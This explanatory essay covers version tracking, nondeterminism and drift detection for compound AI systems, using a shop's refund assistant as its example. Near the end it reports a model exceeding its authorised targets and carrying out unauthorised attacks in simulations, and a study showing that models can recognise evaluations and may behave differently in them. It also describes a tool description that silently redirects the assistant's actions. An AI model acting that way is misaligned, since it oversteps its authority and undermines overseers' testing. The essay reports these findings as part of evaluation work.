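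The documents, the index and the order database keep changing while the assistant runs. The shop can copy them and hash the copies, but the live database will differ from its copy after the next order. Copying also takes time. If the shop copies the documents before a lawyer edits the returns policy, and copies the index after it updates, the index copy will contain a passage that is missing from the document copy, and restoring both would produce a state that never existed.

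The hosted model and the payment service run on other companies' machines, so the shop has no file to hash and can record only the name it requested. Cesarano and Monperrus consider this the hardest case for their lockfile. Enforcing a pin between two companies requires either a local copy of the component or a neutral registry that cannot rewrite its history. Customers of the large model providers typically have neither. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that customers negotiate contracts that require the provider to commit cryptographically to a snapshot of what it serves.

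### Aliases and dated versions

Providers often sell the same model under two kinds of name. A dated version points to one particular release, while an alias points to whichever version the provider currently puts behind it, so the provider can replace the model without any change on the customer's side. tianpan.co's *The Prompt Version Your Team Treated as Independent of the Model Version* (2026) describes how a customer investigating an incident then finds "no deploys" in the log because the deployment took place on the provider's infrastructure. It argues that teams should record prompt and model versions as pairs, for example that they tested prompt v37 with the model version of 15 April and released the two together on 22 April. In the blogger's experience, almost nobody does this.

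A model name can be an alias without looking like one. *CTE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software simulators, accessed DeepSeek V4-Flash under the name "deepseek-chat", which doesn't include a version. According to the paper, anyone who publishes a score should state both the model version and the serving route (the company and interface used to reach the model), because reproducing a score exactly requires both.

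A dated version lets the customer choose when to upgrade, at least until the provider retires it (tianpan.co, *The Ship-and-Pin Trap*, 2026). Cesarano and Monperrus therefore overstate when they write that customers of a hosted model have no version selector. But a dated version may still leave many details unspecified. Engineers often quantize a model, storing its weights with less precision to save memory. This can change its answers, yet people commonly keep using the original name. The serving software also translates the model's operations into instructions for a particular chip, and different translations can give slightly different numbers. *Your Model Is a Dependency* (Soto Valero, 2026) makes the same point, that pinning a model's name does not pin the computation behind it.

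### What AI bills of materials record

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Companies use it mainly to find out quickly whether they run a package with a newly discovered security flaw. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely adopted formats and finds that neither captures the full complexity of AI systems. Researchers and companies have therefore called for AI bills of materials.

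The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) gives the most official description of one, listing minimum contents under seven headings: the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. A team that followed the list would record the version of its whole system, the time of the last update, the components, the data flow between them, and a version and hash for each model. This covers much of the manifest above.

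The guidance is weakest on the parts of the system the shop most needs help recording. Under the guidance, whoever writes the list enters a model's hash as "unknown" if they can't access its file, and the shop would have to do this for its hosted model. There is no separate entry for prompts or for text generation settings such as temperature. The entry for dependencies covers one component including or deriving from another, so it has no obvious place to state that an index needs a particular embedding model. It would be unfair to fault the guidance for not being a recovery plan, since it is voluntary and the agencies wrote it to make supply chains more secure.

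The automated tools describe published models more than running systems. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used a generator from OWASP, a software security organisation. The generator takes the name of a model on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, and collects the licence, documentation and other details from the model's public page. Companies that use hosted models have to list them by hand, according to tianpan.co's *AI Model APIs Are Software Dependencies You Can't See, Pin, or Track* (2026). Many have no central list. Soto Valero cites a 2026 benchmark of 26 systemically important banks in which fewer than half had a central, tool-based inventory of their AI.

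### Claude in August and September 2025

Even a perfect manifest would not have shown customers what went wrong with Claude in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the models. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three.

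On 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version that could take inputs of a million tokens (words or parts of words). At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers sent more short requests to the long-input machines, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. The routing was "sticky", so customers whose first request went to the wrong server were likely to have their follow-up requests go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

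On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty setting on its TPU servers. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The problem affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled back the change.

The remaining fault went back to December 2024. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks from the most likely ones. Engineers had found that on TPUs the most likely token was sometimes missing from the selection. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, used 16-bit numbers for some steps and more precise 32-bit numbers for others, and the two could produce different top tokens. The engineers added a workaround. In late August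 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), they released code that fixed the precision problem, and they removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.

It had also been hiding another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain models and batch sizes that method returned completely wrong results. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled the code back there on 4 September. It rolled the code back for Opus 3 on 12 September, after complaints that fitted the bug. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but they rolled the code back there too as a precaution.

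Anthropic's own tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. The misrouting lasted a month before Anthropic began installing a fix on 4 September. It did not finish installing the fix on its own services and Google's until 16 September.

A customer who had pinned Sonnet 4 to a dated version would have had the same manifest on 31 August as on 4 August, before the trouble. Differently configured servers could have answered requests from two customers with identical manifests in the same minute, and a record made once per release cannot capture that difference. Cesarano and Monperrus propose attaching the identifiers of the model, prompt, index, filter settings and text generation settings to every response. In Anthropic's case, the useful identifier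 would have been the server's, which only Anthropic could have supplied.

The repair changed the system again. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and moved more calculations to 32-bit numbers. It warned that this could slightly change which tokens were on the list and that, in rare cases, customers might benefit from adjusting their settings. Claude could therefore behave slightly differently than it had in July, even though its name was the same.

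### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Two identical requests can produce different answers even when every server is working correctly. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the serving software usually picks the next token at random, favouring the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time.

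Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an open model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000. The same happens at each later step, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, and their sum of 1008 rounds to 1010.

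The order in which numbers are added depends on how busy the server is. To save time, servers process several customers' requests in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum of four numbers. When a batch contains one request, the chip splits the sum between two processors so that neither is idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When it contains four, each processor has enough work to handle whole sums, and adds from left to right. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

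Most of these differences are too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token is then generated from different text. In one experiment in *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026), a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 after about 280 tokens, which put another token ahead.

Thinking Machines Lab is probably right that batching is the main reason the same request can get different answers. It rejects the popular explanation that the many processors on a chip finish in an unpredictable order. Its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time. But batching is not the only cause. Qi and colleagues found that on one type of NVIDIA chip, a standard software component gave varying answers even to a request that ran alone. *Understanding and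 Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and type of GPUs can also change responses.

Qi and colleagues report that changing only the batch also changed the tool call for two of 188 queries from a standard test of tool use. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. If refund requests behaved similarly, a few borderline ones in every few hundred requests might get a different decision at a busy hour than at a quiet one.

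### What identical answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab removed the dependence on batch size by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, so that they always add numbers in the same order. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new kernels instead of 26.

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this kind of mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents it for certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced it for SGLang, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting slowdown at about 34%. The slowdown can be much larger. In a test for *LLM-42* (2026), only one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, but the whole batch had to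 use the slower kernels, and total output fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

Methods from the second half of 2026 are faster. Zhao and colleagues keep most of the fast kernels. They process each customer's input separately, then generate the answers in batches padded to one constant size, which keeps the order of addition the same. This gave 15% to 324% more throughput than the rewritten kernels. Qi and colleagues fix the shape of the batch around chosen requests, which took 5.4% to 6.9% longer than ordinary vLLM. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels already add in a constant order, and that the order changes because the software switches between kernels as the batch changes. They hold constant the few values that determine which kernel is used. Their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to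 10.3 times for the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built kernels with a constant order of addition into its training and serving software with minimal overhead.

All of these guarantees have the same limit. Xin and colleagues write a model's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

where x is the prompt, s is the seed that determines the random choices, M is the model's code and weights, D is the deployment (the serving software, the type of chip and the way chips share the work), T is the set of values that they hold constant, and B is everything about the batch. The method guarantees the same y for any B, but only while M, D and T stay the same. Zhao and colleagues likewise exclude changes of chip, kernel version, number format or the number of chips that share a model. The formula also works as a list of what to record. For its hosted model,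 the shop knows x and perhaps s, and has only a name for the rest.

The built-in deterministic modes don't always do what users might expect, either. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores for every possible next token, bit by bit. With one small Llama model, the scores from one of SGLang's deterministic settings matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between text generated token by token and the same text supplied as input. With a small Gemma model, all four deterministic settings tested, two in each program, produced mismatches in every type of comparison, including the one that varied the batch. The team's own serving program, which has a machine-checked proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons but ran more slowly than the ordinary modes. Qin and colleagues note that a system can be deterministic by their definition and still produce wrong output.

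A company that runs an open model on its own machines can therefore treat it much like the other files in the manifest. It can hash the weights, record the serving software and the chips, and perhaps accept a slowdown of a few per cent to get repeatable answers. It can then replay one saved request every morning. If even one bit of the scores differed, something in M, D or T would have changed, though the check would not show whether the change did any harm.

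The shop cannot do this with its hosted model, because a changed bit might only mean that the provider's servers were busy. tianpan.co suggests that the nearest thing to a lockfile is a fixed set of inputs with known expected outputs, which the shop runs repeatedly. If the assistant gets 396 of the 400 refund conversations right one week and 391 the next, the staff still have to work out whether the model has changed or the difference is due to chance.

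## How does a system drift when its operators change nothing?

Even if the shop's staff released nothing between the week the assistant got 396 test conversations right and the week it got 391, its behaviour could still have changed, because other people control much of what it relies on. Administrators of ordinary computers have dealt with drift for decades, and some of their remedies also work for a compound AI system.

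### Drift on ordinary computers

Traugott and Brown (2002), in *Why Order Matters*, distinguish three ways of managing a group of computers:

- **Divergence:** administrators repair each machine by hand, so the machines move away from the baseline and from one another.
- **Convergence:** a program regularly compares chosen settings with a written description and corrects any that differ. Each machine moves towards the description, but anything the description omits can stay wrong.
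- **Congruence:** every machine matches a complete description, because administrators start them all from the same point and apply the same changes in the same order.

The order of changes matters because a computer's maintenance software is part of what it maintains. Suppose a new version of the update program needs a new version of a shared library. A machine that installs the library first ends up with both, but one that installs the update program first can't install the library, because the program won't start without it. Traugott and Brown conclude that administrators have to repeat changes in production in the order they tested them. They argue that a fixed order also appears to be the cheapest way to manage many machines, since the alternatives need more testing or carry more risk.

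Mark Burgess, who created the configuration tool cfengine, favoured convergence. In *Computer Immunology* (1998), he argued that computers would need self-healing processes like those of living things, because people could not keep repairing every machine. GNU, the free-software project, describes cfengine as a program that compares machines with a model of how they should look and corrects the deviations. A convergent tool adds a line to a settings file only if the line is missing, so administrators can run it every hour, whereas a simple script would add the line again each time. *A Tiny Overview of Cfengine* put the number of machines running cfengine at close to a million.

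Companies often use files to describe the servers and networks they rent from cloud providers, and a tool such as Terraform creates them from those files. The running systems still drift from these files. *RIVA* (2026) attributes this partly to emergency fixes and automatic scaling, and partly to inconsistencies on the provider's side that create a resource with the wrong settings without reporting an error. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) reports, from interviews at a major cloud provider, that engineers bypassed the files to tune performance or to turn on extra logging during a fault. Many of these changes were valid, so a tool that automatically reversed every deviation would sometimes undo a repair.

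People stop reading alerts when every deviation triggers one. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, ranked changes by severity across more than 150 sets of Terraform-managed resources on Amazon's cloud. Filtering out the minor changes cut alerts by 73% and kept 94% of the changes relevant to security. These figures don't measure how often drift occurs.

### Which remedies carry over

The shop can protect its own files much as cfengine protects a server's. Every night, a program could hash the system prompt, compare the hash with the one in the manifest, and restore the approved text if they differ. An unrecorded edit by the marketing staff would then last less than a day.

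Loading order matters for the assistant too. Suppose the indexing software skips any passage that closely resembles one it already holds. It will keep whichever policy it loads first, the old one with a 14-day limit or the current one with a 30-day limit. Two indexes built from the same documents in different orders would give the kettle customer different answers, so the shop has to record the loading order or keep a copy of the finished index.

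Behaviour is harder to correct than a prompt. Convergence needs a description of the desired condition and an operation that brings the system closer to it. For a prompt, these are the approved text and a copy command. For refund decisions, the shop can describe the desired condition with an evaluation, but it has no command that corrects them. Congruence needs a complete description, and the shop has only a name for its hosted model. The nightly comparison would detect a changed prompt but not a change in the answers that the same prompt produces.

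### Four routes through the support assistant

New documents can change the assistant's answers without anyone editing the old ones. Suppose the shop's software automatically adds articles from its website to the index, and each search returns the three best-matching passages. For the question about the leaking kettle, the passage with the 30-day rule scores 0.81 and comes second. Then the website publishes several articles on kettle care, three of which score above 0.84. The rule drops to fifth place and no longer reaches the model, although its passage is still in the index and the same embedding model produced every vector. Comparing files would reveal the new articles but not that they had displaced the rule. The staff would have to save the passages returned for a fixed set of questions, then rerun those questions regularly and compare the results.

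The owner of a tool can change what it returns. Suppose the shop's assistant uses a courier's tracking tool, and the courier switches from British to American dates. A kettle delivered on 3 April now appears as 04/03, which the assistant reads as 4 March. The tool produces no error. When the customer asks for a refund on 20 April, the assistant counts 47 days since delivery instead of 17 and refuses.

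Editing a tool's description can have a similar effect. The model reads each tool's description to choose which one to call. If the courier adds that its tool "can also arrange compensation for late parcels", the assistant may start arranging compensation. The courier has in effect edited the assistant's instructions, although the hash of the system prompt is the same.

Customers can also start asking for different things, as they do when they return presents in January. Suppose the assistant handles 99% of ordinary refund requests correctly but only 80% of those about presents. In November, 5% of requests are about presents, so its accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80% = 98.05%. In January the share rises to 40%, so accuracy falls to 0.60 × 99% + 0.40 × 80% = 91.4%, and the error rate more than quadruples. A fixed set of test conversations would not show this, so the staff also have to compare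 the mix of real requests with the mix in the test.

Finally, the provider can change the hosted model or the software around it. The assistant might then start asking for a photograph of the fault before every refund, or stop using the format that the refund tool expects. Researchers have studied this cause of drift most closely, beginning with a much-disputed test of GPT-4.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

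*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. In one task, the models had to think step by step and then say whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The best-known objection is that every number in the test was prime. This was true of the paper's first version, in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% on 500 primes, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither was really checking whether the numbers were prime. The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised test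 with 500 primes and 500 composites, to which the objection no longer applies.

The two tests of composites still seem to disagree about the March version. If it again recognised about 97.6% of the primes, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites to average 84%. The results probably differ because the tests used different kinds of composites. The critics used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where more than four-fifths of composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so the March version may simply have been good at spotting easy cases.

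Most of the fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the instruction to think step by step. With that instruction, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote four. Without it, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. The critics therefore distinguish capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. They find no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, and they are right that the study doesn't show a general decline. But as they acknowledge, a company whose prompt relied on the old behaviour would still have had a broken product.

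OpenAI offered the March and June models as separate dated versions, so the study compared two known releases and did not show a provider changing a model under a fixed name. Later studies come closer to showing this. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, found that OpenAI's models behaved very differently in early October than in mid-August through the same interface. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that the name used for ChatGPT-5 is an alias.

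More specific model names don't remove the problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used the most specific name available for a hosted model and still found drift. One part of the bias it measured had halved while a related part stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have missed the change. The model had also begun refusing two veterinary questions.

Some apparent drift may be chance. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, and suggests that a silent infrastructure change was the cause. A single failure is weak evidence of such a change, since the same model can write different code each time. Kaplan argues that researchers first have to measure how often an unchanged model's answers differ between runs, and notes that the GPT-4 study reported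 rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) made such a comparison by having chatbots score the same items repeatedly. For every model, scores from consecutive days differed more than scores from two runs on one day. For presidential actions, the extra difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points. Scores that several models gave 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, compared with 0.67 to 0.88 between those models and others on the same day. Ordinary variation within a day accounts for part of the 25-day difference. The test ran in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, which may have increased the drift.

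### Comparing two collections of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test that needs only a model's answers. The shop could use it on its hosted model as follows:

1. On a day when the assistant is working well, send 25 fixed prompts to the model ten times each, with the temperature at 1, and save the 250 answers as collection A.
2. Some weeks later, do the same again and save the answers as collection B.
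3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. If the provider returns only text, count matching characters instead.
4. Average these counts for pairs within A, pairs within B, and pairs with one answer from each, and combine the three averages into a distance.
5. Shuffle the 500 answers, divide them at random into two new collections and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the model's answers have changed.

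Writing S for the average number of matches, the distance is

D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 S(A, B)

Suppose two answers from the same collection, whether A or B, match at 20 of 50 positions on average. If the model has not changed, an answer from A and one from B should also match at about 20, so D is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If they match at only 17, D is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. Shuffling shows how large D can get by chance.

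Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, the probability that it detects a real change. The median power was 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in their text). When they replaced a model with a completely different one, the test detected the change every time, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where power was about 75%. The test was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

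They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) that offered Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave different answers from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

A closed model has no published weights to compare against, so the shop can only compare the model's current answers with its earlier ones. That shows whether the service has changed since March, but not whether it was the advertised model in March. If the shop ran the test daily, the 95% threshold would produce about 18 false alarms a year. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to companies that resell access to models, warns that passing doesn't certify faithful service, because the test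 covers only the prompts used.

### Cheaper tests for frequent checks

Some providers return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. These contain more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and requested one token in reply. They averaged each token's log probability across requests in each of two periods and compared the averages, again using shuffling to allow for chance.

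Accuracy here is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher suspicion score than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The new method scored 0.915 and would cost $0.14 a year for hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Model Equality Testing scored 0.670 in the same comparison and would cost $146. The new method could also detect a single step of fine-tuning, which means further training on one example.

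Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody confirmed the changes. Two providers did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't show what changed. It also depends on log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them.

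*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for log probabilities by searching for inputs on which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. If a small change to the model raises one token's score by Δ, that token becomes e^(Δ/T) times as likely as the other at temperature T. With Δ = 0.01 and T = 1, the ratio is 1.01, which is too small to notice. With T = 0.001, it is about 22,000, so a model that chose each token about half the time now almost always chooses the one whose score rose.

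To find such inputs, they sent many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that produced different first tokens. They then recorded 50 answers to each of five prompts and later compared these with three new answers to each. The method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, it found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to one with 14 billion.

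The method depends partly on the rounding differences that batching causes. If a provider switched to kernels that always add in the same order, many of the near-ties would probably disappear and the test would report a change, even if the weights stayed the same. A separate search found no usable input for about a fifth of the 131 endpoints it covered.

### Deciding what counts as the same model

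A sensitive test also detects changes that customers might consider legitimate. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers use different temperatures, default prompts and repetition penalties, and seldom document them. It tested older methods on endpoints that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. Once adjusted to accept the range of honest settings, neither Model Equality Testing nor the rank-based test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) detected the substitution with 200 requests.

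The rank-based test compares each of the endpoint's answers with many that the auditor generates from a trusted local copy of the model. If the two models are the same, the endpoint's answers should be spread evenly through the ranking. The test needs only one request per prompt and can use ordinary questions, so a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise these requests and route them to the genuine model.

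*API-TAIL* also uses a local copy to measure how surprising each answer is. It first fits one temperature to the whole batch of answers, which removes most of the effect of honest settings, and then counts the answers that are still very unusual. With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 in provider charges, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Its false alarm rate was below 7% on each of 26 honest endpoints. But in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

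Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, apply a stricter standard for whether two models are the same. Their method requests random numbers and strings, because each model's answers are biased in their own way. It flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model as different, which they attribute to real differences in number precision and kernels. When a provider sent 30% of requests to a substitute model, the method detected it 85% of the time, with 1.7% false alarms, though only for pairs of models that earlier tests had shown it could distinguish. It doesn't target changes in temperature or in how much a model reasons before answering.

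A system's behaviour can change a great deal when a provider changes how much its model reasons. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. These were deliberate changes to a small model, but they suggest that a provider could expose an existing fault by shortening the reasoning to save money. A customer who had tested only with reasoning on would not have seen that fault.

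Faults that affect a small share of requests are also easy to miss. Anthropic's routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If a customer had sent 15 test requests a day, as in the trial on 53 endpoints, and each had gone to a random server, the chance of at least one reaching a wrong server would have been 1 − 0.992¹⁵, or about 11% a day. One odd answer would not have been enough to raise an alarm. The routing was in fact sticky, so a monitoring account could have received normal answers for weeks while another customer's requests kept going to the wrong servers.

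## How much testing justifies calling a combination good?

Monitoring can show that the assistant has changed, but the shop needs tests to decide whether a combination of components is good. If the shop keeps four versions of each of the five components, so that staff can go back to an older one, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Testing each one on the 400 refund conversations would take 409,600 runs, and every new release would add more.

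### Covering every pair of versions

The shop can do far less if most faults come from two versions that don't fit together, such as a prompt that asks for pence and a refund tool that takes pounds. It then has to test each pair of versions together only once, and one test covers many pairs. A covering array is a list of combinations in which every pair appears. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give a small example with two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols, which takes four tests instead of eight. The same pattern works for an old and a new version of the shop's model, prompt and filter:

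| Test | Model | Prompt | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | old | old |
| 2 | old | new | new |
| 3 | new | old | new |
| 4 | new | new | old |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of old and new.

The full assistant has ten pairs of components, and each has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of versions, which makes 160 version pairs in total. Each combination contains ten of these, so the shop needs at least 16 tests to cover them all, and a well-chosen set of 16 is enough. Similarly, 64 combinations can cover all 640 triples. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate such sets, including ACTS, which according to NIST can cover anything from pairs to groups of six.

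The case for stopping at pairs or triples is based on records of past failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure in several kinds of software. In a NASA database, about two-thirds of the failures needed only one particular value, 93% needed at most two and 98% at most three. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues reported lower figures for a web server, where single values triggered roughly 40% of failures and pairs another 30%. NIST reports never having seen a failure that needed more than six factors.

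Kuhn and colleagues cite an older study of RAX, an early AI expert system that planned spacecraft operations without human help. Testing all pairs of input values found more than 80% of the bugs that kept RAX from producing a correct plan, or any plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

It is less clear that the rule holds for a compound AI system. Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument to variables with a small set of discrete values. The shop's component versions fit that description, but its customers' messages don't. Recent work on AI mostly uses covering arrays to vary the inputs. *TestifAI* (2026) describes tests of deep-learning systems that combine input distortions two at a time. It notes that these methods aim for variety and coverage and don't predict how the distortions will interact. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing language-model applications,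 uses four-way combinations of features as one of its baselines because covering every combination would be infeasible.

*AgentAssay* (2026) comes closer to the shop's problem. It measures the share of the intended models that a team has tested its agent with, then combines this with four other measures of coverage in a geometric mean. A zero on any measure makes the total zero, but a low score above zero lowers the total less. A team that had tested one model out of four and had full marks on everything else would score 0.25^(1/5), or about 0.76, which looks respectable even though the team hasn't tried the agent with the other three models.

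Even a complete covering array may leave out the combination that matters most. The four tests in the table don't include the new model, new prompt and new filter together, which is probably what the shop wants to release. Swapping "old" and "new" in the last column would add it. The other tests are useful mainly in emergencies, because they show which components the shop can roll back without rolling back the others.

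The method also assumes that a bad pair fails when somebody tests it. In the earlier example, the new model with the old filter let 20 unsafe answers in every 10,000 reach customers. That pair appears in only one combination in a 16-test array. If the staff checked 400 answers from that combination, they would have about a 45% chance (0.998⁴⁰⁰) of seeing no unsafe ones.

### What a clean test rules out

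Suppose a system fails in a share p of conversations, and that each failure is independent of the others. The probability of n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that could still plausibly have produced a clean test:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 clean conversations, the 95% upper bound is therefore 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. For a large service with a million conversations a day, the bound leaves room for a great many failures:

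| Clean test conversations | Failure rate ruled out | Failures a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | above 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | above 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | above 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is higher if the test finds failures. The assistant got 396 of its 400 conversations right, an observed failure rate of 1%, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

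Repeating the same prompts doesn't add independent evidence about what other customers might ask. If the 300 runs are 30 prompts sent ten times each, they show fairly well how the assistant handles those 30 requests. But as a sample of customer requests, the test has a size of 30. Since 3/30 is 10%, one customer in ten could be asking for something the assistant always gets wrong.

Choosing the best of several combinations weakens the evidence too. A combination that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 300 conversations without a failure. If the shop tests 16 such combinations, the chance that at least one gets through without a failure is about 55%. The staff should test the winner again on new conversations before they rely on its score.

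A reported failure rate of zero also means little without the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new evaluation, compared with 48% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but if the evaluation had 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Results also depend on which situations the testers choose. Later the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

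### Test prompts and real conversations

The 3/n bound applies to real use only if the test conversations resemble real ones. Usually they don't, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked a model to tell OpenAI's evaluations from real ChatGPT conversations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the evaluation transcripts as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

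To address this, the team replayed conversations that users had had with an older model. They cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The shop could do the same with last month's refund requests, as long as it replaced the refund tool with a dummy so that no money moved.

When the real frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, these replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases that allowed a comparison, while OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts did so in 7. The replays predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as with the previous model.

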